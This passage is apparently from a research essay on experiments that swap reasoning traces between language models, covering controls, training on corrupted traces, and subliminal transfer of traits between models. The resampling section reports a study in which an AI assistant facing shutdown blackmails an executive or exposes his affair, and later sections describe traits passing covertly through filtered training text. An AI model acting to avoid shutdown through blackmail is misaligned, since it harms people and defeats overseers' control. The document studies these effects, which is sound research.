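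The source part still may not reflect who wrote the trace. Suppose another run of the same model reaches the same answer on 80% of questions, and the other model does so on 60%. Suppose also that the judge accepts 72% of A's answers when the trace supports them and 7% when it doesn't, whoever wrote the trace. The judge would then accept 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 7% = 59% of A's answers with a trace from another run and 0.6 × 72% + 0.4 × 7% = 46% with a trace from the other model, as in the table. Rates of 60% and 5% reproduce the row for B. A judge that checks whether the trace and answer reach the same conclusion could therefore produce the whole table, because two different models disagree more often than two runs of one model do.

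### Holding the answer fixed

To rule that out, the experimenter can keep only the questions on which all the traces reach the same answer. In the example, acceptance would be 72% for A's answers and 60% for B's in every column, and both parts of the advantage would disappear.

This control does not remove differences in wording and method, or conflicts within the trace. In one case from Napa and colleagues, Qwen3-235B flagged a replacement trace because its derivation supported option D but its conclusion named option C. Questions on which models agree also tend to be easier, so the trace may matter less on them.

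In a supplied-trace swap, the final answer is the outcome, so the experimenter should choose the questions using separate runs. If the experimenter chose questions on which A and B gave the same answer in the measured runs, the two matched cells would necessarily have equal accuracy.

### Paraphrasing every trace

A third model can rewrite all the traces to remove the original model's style. If it rewrote only the mismatched traces, the paraphrasing would be another difference between matched and mismatched pairs. If an interaction remains after all the traces are rewritten, the original model's style can't explain it, but the content, the order of the steps or the stated conclusion still could, since the rewriting preserves them.

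An interaction that disappears after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. The answering models may have been reacting to unfamiliar wording, or the wording itself may have caused the behaviour. In the investment example, a paraphrase could delete a phrase in A's trace that triggers the recommendation. The matched cell would then fall to the level of the others, even though the original interaction was real.

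Paraphrasing everything can also make every trace look foreign. Researchers can instead rewrite each trace in the style of the model that will read it. When Wang and colleagues showed Opus 4.5 five of its own normal replies before it wrote the inserts, its detection rates for the three kinds of insert fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

### Resampling instead of editing

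With resampling, the model writes the replacement text itself. The experimenter cuts a trace, draws many continuations, and keeps those with the desired meaning. Macar and colleagues compared this with inserting three kinds of sentences, in scenarios where an AI assistant facing shutdown could blackmail an executive or expose his affair. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or otherwise invited the model to reconsider. Inserted sentences had little effect on the rates of blackmail and exposure, while resampled ones had much larger effects and for some targets eliminated the behaviour.

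They also classified what happened in the trace immediately afterwards. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the new sentence had no effect on the reasoning that followed. The last column is from a similar test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Exposure | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model's trace | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
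| Same model, another trace | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In the blackmail and mathematics columns, it made almost no difference whether an inserted sentence came from the same model or another one. How well the sentence fits the surrounding text seems to matter more there than which model wrote it. But on mathematics problems, resampled sentences were the most likely to have no effect, so resampling doesn't always give the larger estimate.

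Resampling's advantage over insertion may come partly from the resampled sentences being more relevant to the text before them. A model's continuation depends only on the preceding text, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect however the experimenter obtained it. The resampled sentences must therefore have differed in content from the inserted ones. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responded to a specific plan, whereas many of the inserted sentences were general remarks such as "But I'm not sure". The advantage needn't mean that models detect and reject inserted sentences.

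In a swap experiment, resampling would mean drawing many traces from B and keeping those that share the relevant feature of A's trace, such as an argument for the risky investment. B would then answer from text it wrote itself, which removes both the join between the two models' text and the foreign style. Anything else that tends to accompany the feature in B's traces could still affect the answer, and the method is impossible if B never produces the feature.

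### Comparing equally improbable pairs

The last control measures how unexpected each trace is to the model that reads it. For a trace of n tokens, the average surprisal is

surprisal = −(1/n) × the sum of ln p(token given all earlier text)

where p is the probability that the reading model assigns to each token. The experimenter then compares matched and mismatched pairs with similar surprisal, preferably on the same question. If the matched pairs still show more of the behaviour, general unfamiliarity doesn't explain it.

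Average surprisal can hide a single conspicuous token. A changed digit with a probability of 1 in 20,000 has a surprisal of about 10 nats, but it raises the average of a 1,000-token trace by only 0.01 nats. Experimenters should therefore also compare the most surprising passage in each trace. Even then, equally improbable texts can differ in how well they fit. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent choose inserted sentences with the help of token probabilities, and the inserted sentences still had smaller effects than resampled ones.

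Comparable pairs may also be hard to find. A model usually assigns lower surprisal to its own traces than to other models' traces, so matched pairs with high surprisal will be unusual, perhaps coming from runs in which the model's reasoning was confused.

Comparing only equally familiar traces also risks removing part of the effect under study. If B ignores a phrase from A's trace because B has rarely encountered it, the phrase's unfamiliarity is the reason the behaviour depends on the pairing. Whether to control for unfamiliarity depends on what the mismatched cell is for. A developer who plans to give A's traces to B needs to know how B will respond to them, including how it responds to unfamiliar phrases. A researcher who uses the mismatched cell to infer how A's trace works in an ordinary run has more reason to control for unfamiliarity.

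## Whether the results carry over to training

Most of the experiments so far measure what a model does with a trace in its context. The model's weights stay the same, so the trace has no effect on the next conversation. But developers also use traces and answers as training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a student model is given thousands of questions, each followed by a trace and an answer, and training adjusts its weights to make each token of the trace and answer more probable given the text before it. The experimenter then measures how the trained student behaves on new questions, for which it writes its own traces and answers.

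Results from models that only read swapped traces may not carry over to training, because training can change how a model uses traces. A model that reads one misleading trace relies on what it learned earlier to respond. A student trained on thousands of misleading traces, each followed by the right answer, has to learn to get those answers from the question instead, and it could end up answering well while writing useless traces.

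### Wrong traces with right answers

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this case with questions about a supplied text. CoTemp QA asks which events in a person's life overlapped (3,798 training and 950 test questions), MARCO contains real search queries (5,000 and 1,000), and bAbI tests skills such as counting and deduction (3,773 and 376). The researchers used a rule-based method to generate short traces for the training questions. Correct traces named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact, while wrong traces gave a wrong type and a wrong fact. The final answer in the training data was always correct. The table shows the students' accuracy on the test questions, in percent.

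| Student and dataset | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Effect of correct traces (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | −11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | +6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | −0.8 |
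| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | +8.2 |

The effect of correct traces changes sign from row to row and averages less than one point. However, training on traces adds little on these tasks. In every row except Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, students trained on answers alone scored within four points of the better trace condition or beat it.

Right answers often followed wrong traces. On bAbI, 71.5% of responses had a right answer after a wrong trace, and only 22.6% had both right. These shares sum to roughly the accuracy of the students trained on correct traces, so they probably describe those students. On MARCO, the shares were 32.7% and 2.5%. On CoTemp, 25.7% of responses had a right answer after a wrong trace.

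The bAbI students trained on wrong traces are a clearer case, because they never quoted the right facts yet answered 95.2% and 86.2% of the questions correctly. On the other datasets, students trained on wrong traces didn't reliably write wrong traces. The small CoTemp students still quoted the right fact 57% and 74% of the time, and the MARCO students trained on wrong traces did so more often than those trained on correct ones. The accuracy comparisons on those two datasets are therefore between two kinds of training data, not between students that write good traces and students that write bad ones.

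Bhambri and colleagues also found no significant association between correct traces and correct answers in the student models trained on incorrect traces. They concluded that the two are independent, but the lack of a significant association doesn't establish independence.

The training answers were always right, so this experiment fills only two of the four cells. It gives the simple effect of the trace when the answer is right, but it can't estimate the interaction, because neither right nor wrong traces were paired with wrong answers.

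### Training on all four combinations

*Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025) deliberately gives a student model rationales paired with wrong answers, a combination that Bhambri and colleagues did not include. It concludes that students learn consistency between reasoning and outcome as well as the reasoning itself.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on all four combinations of right and wrong traces and answers. They took correct solutions to grade-school math problems, inserted one of six kinds of error, and carried the error through to the final answer. They then swapped answers to make the two mismatched combinations. They varied the share of corrupted examples from 10% to 100%.

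Accuracy (here, the share of problems solved in at least one of two attempts) was 43.6% after training on correct solutions. When every example was corrupted, it averaged 13.8% over the three corrupted combinations. That average doesn't show how each combination did, but it does limit the interaction. Let the first digit of Y be 1 for a right trace and the second be 1 for a right answer. If 13.8% is a plain average, Y10 + Y01 + Y00 = 41.4, so

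I = Y11 + Y00 − (Y10 + Y01) = 43.6 − 41.4 + 2 × Y00 = 2.2 + 2 × Y00

Because Y00 can't be negative, the estimated interaction is at least 2.2 points. If students trained on wrong traces with wrong answers solved 10% of the problems, it would be 22 points. A difference of 2.2 points is too small to distinguish from chance, since the test has 1,319 questions and the 43.6% comes from a single configuration.

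Nearly all of these differences disappeared when Misra and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. At every level of corruption, average accuracy came within 0.5 points of the 60.7% reached by the model that had started from correct solutions. A model fine-tuned on just eight three-line examples with wrong sums reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% when it skipped fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a trace. But the reward directly penalised the fault that the corrupted data had introduced, and a fault that the reward doesn't measure might survive reinforcement learning.

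### Selecting traces by their answers

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept each trace with its own answer and sorted the solutions by whether the answer was right. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, producing 22,222 solutions with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They trained separate students on each set. The table shows the students' average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks after training with the standard objective.

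| Student | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across two training objectives, students trained on wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as the other students. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the training problems rose by 21.5 points after it trained on wrong solutions to them, so the students didn't simply memorise the errors.

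This design compares only matched pairs, right traces with right answers against wrong traces with wrong answers. The difference, Y11 − Y00, combines the effects of the trace and the answer with their interaction, so it could be small because larger effects cancel out. To separate these effects, the experimenter has to recombine traces and answers, for example by putting the right answer after a wrong trace.

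Selection also changes which problems appear. A problem that Qwen3-4B always solves contributes 16 solutions to the correct set and none to the wrong set, so the wrong set contains more hard problems. The wrong set is also 16% larger.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong solutions are nearly right. In their example, a solution recognises that the terms of a product cancel but starts the product at 2 instead of 1. This may explain why their students did so much better than those of Misra and colleagues. A student can learn an error that an experimenter inserts by rule into every example, but a competent model's occasional slips vary from one solution to the next.

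### Traces from the student or from another model

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student learns better from its own traces. They trained reasoning models to think for less time on easy problems, using 1,000 examples built from each model's own traces. In one comparison, they instead used traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

| Training traces | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) |
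|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1's | 43.3 | 26.7 |
| Another external set | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Student's own, right answers only | 43.3 | 33.3 |

Both competitions have 30 problems, so the student's own traces were ahead of DeepSeek-R1's by two problems on AIME and eight on HMMT. The larger gap is about two standard errors, but the two external sets differ from each other by almost as much. The 53.3% may also be luck. The untrained model's scores in this comparison nearly match Qwen3-4B-Thinking's in the main results, where the same method scored only 32.7% on HMMT, averaged over 16 responses per problem. The last row is weak evidence about the effect of filtering out wrong answers, because the filter also cut the training set from about 1,000 examples to 421.

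Wang's *TraceForge* experiment had a similar result. With Fable 5's answers held fixed, the student trained on traces in the style of its own model family scored higher than the one trained on Fable 5's own traces, by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+, both coding benchmarks. But each condition had only one training run, and the HumanEval+ score of the student trained on Fable 5's traces went from 66% to 34% and back to 65% between checkpoints. A familiar style isn't enough, since training on traces and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, which belongs to the student's own family, gave much lower scores (47% and 25%).

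Neither experiment includes a second student from another family, so each gives only a simple effect of the trace source for one student. If DeepSeek-R1's traces were also worse for a student built on DeepSeek-R1, the advantage of Qwen's traces would not come from a match between the traces and the student.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Stronger evidence that the learner matters comes from subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes text unrelated to the trait. The experimenters filter out any reference to the trait and train a student model on the rest, and the student acquires the trait. The original study used number sequences, computer code and reasoning traces, according to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der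 Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026). Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Owls* that the fondness for owls passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Abilities can pass this way as well as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

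Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect as the student learning to reproduce a shift in one direction in the teacher's internal activations. Different models represent concepts differently, so the same text may not shift another model's activations in the corresponding direction. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, attribute the effect to accidental connections in a model's weights. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, the transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They conclude that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

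That conclusion is too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. The teachers preferred a particular animal and wrote numbers for the students to train on. The table shows the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than any control student was, and the median gain among those students.

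| Teacher and student | Students above all controls (%) | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37 | 2.1 |
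| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so a shared base isn't necessary, though it makes a large difference. The median gains in the weaker rows are inflated because they exclude the students that didn't beat the controls.

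Sometimes little transfers between teacher and student even when they share a base model. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B but saw almost none in Ministral-8B. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a system prompt gave the teacher its trait.

The form of the training signal matters too. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary prose can carry a trait between architectures, and suggests that most of the original attempts failed partly because they used numbers. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every next token in text that the students wrote themselves. A preference then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the teacher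 built on a different model than from one built on its own base.

The training method also affects whether subliminal learning occurs. Blank and colleagues saw it only with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found it typically absent when all the weights could change, but Tang and colleagues produced it in a Pythia model by training all the weights.

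In the subliminal learning experiments, the interaction is between the teacher's base model and the student's. Number sequences have no separate trace and answer, and when the teacher writes reasoning traces, it writes the answers too. The experiments therefore can't show whether a student needs A's traces together with A's answers. The interaction resembles the same-family advantage at answer time, except that the second model learns from the text instead of answering from it.

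It also creates a problem for training on swapped pairs. If the student shares a base with model A but not with model B, it may pick up traits from A's text that it can't pick up from B's, regardless of the content of either. The experimenter should choose a student unrelated to both models, or repeat the experiment with a student built on each model's base.

### A full training experiment

Suppose again that model A often recommends a risky investment and model B rarely does, and a developer wants to know which part of A's output passes this tendency on to a model trained on it. The experiment needs four datasets covering the same questions, one for each cell of the 2×2 table (AA, AB, BA and BB, with the trace source first).

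The experimenter trains separate students on each dataset, using the same starting model and settings. The experimenter then measures how often the students recommend the investment on new questions, where they write both the trace and the answer. If only the AA students recommend it, students need both A's traces and A's answers to learn the habit. The experimenter should also read the students' traces, because training on contradictory pairs may teach a student to ignore its own reasoning. Two more datasets, which pair each model's answers with its own traces from a different run, would help show how much of an interaction comes from such contradictions.

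The datasets should contain equal numbers of tokens. When Yu and colleagues added five wrong solutions for each of 512 right ones, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.4%, but the training set also became six times as large. An additive effect of trace length would cancel in the interaction but distort the main effect of the trace. Cutting long traces short would remove their conclusions, so it is better to choose questions on which A's and B's traces are similar in length. The same applies to the answers.

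Traces and answers can have unequal weight in training even when the totals are equal. If a trace has 2,000 tokens and an answer has 50, the answer supplies 2.4% of the tokens that the student learns to predict. A small effect of the answer source could just reflect that share. Keeping the text fixed and changing which tokens count in training is one way to check. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) does this with responses that end in a wrong number, training on the whole response, only the part before the answer, or only the ending.

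Each cell needs several training seeds, which set the random choices in training such as the order of the examples. The seed is the unit of analysis, because a thousand answers from one student measure that student precisely but say little about how another run on the same data would turn out. Suppose the rates of students trained on the same dataset have a standard deviation of 4 points. With five seeds per cell,

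standard error of I = √(4 × 4² / 5) = 3.6 points

Treating 1,000 answers from each student as independent would instead give a standard error of about 1.4 points at rates near one half. With the correct standard error, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of roughly 10 points. Detecting a 5-point interaction with the same probability would take about 20 seeds per cell, or 80 training runs.

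Van der Weijden and colleagues used five seeds for each trait but the same 10,000 examples every time, so the variation between their runs reflects the randomness of training but not of the teacher's writing. To draw conclusions about A's traces in general, the experimenter should have A and B write new traces and answers for each seed and build all four datasets from them.
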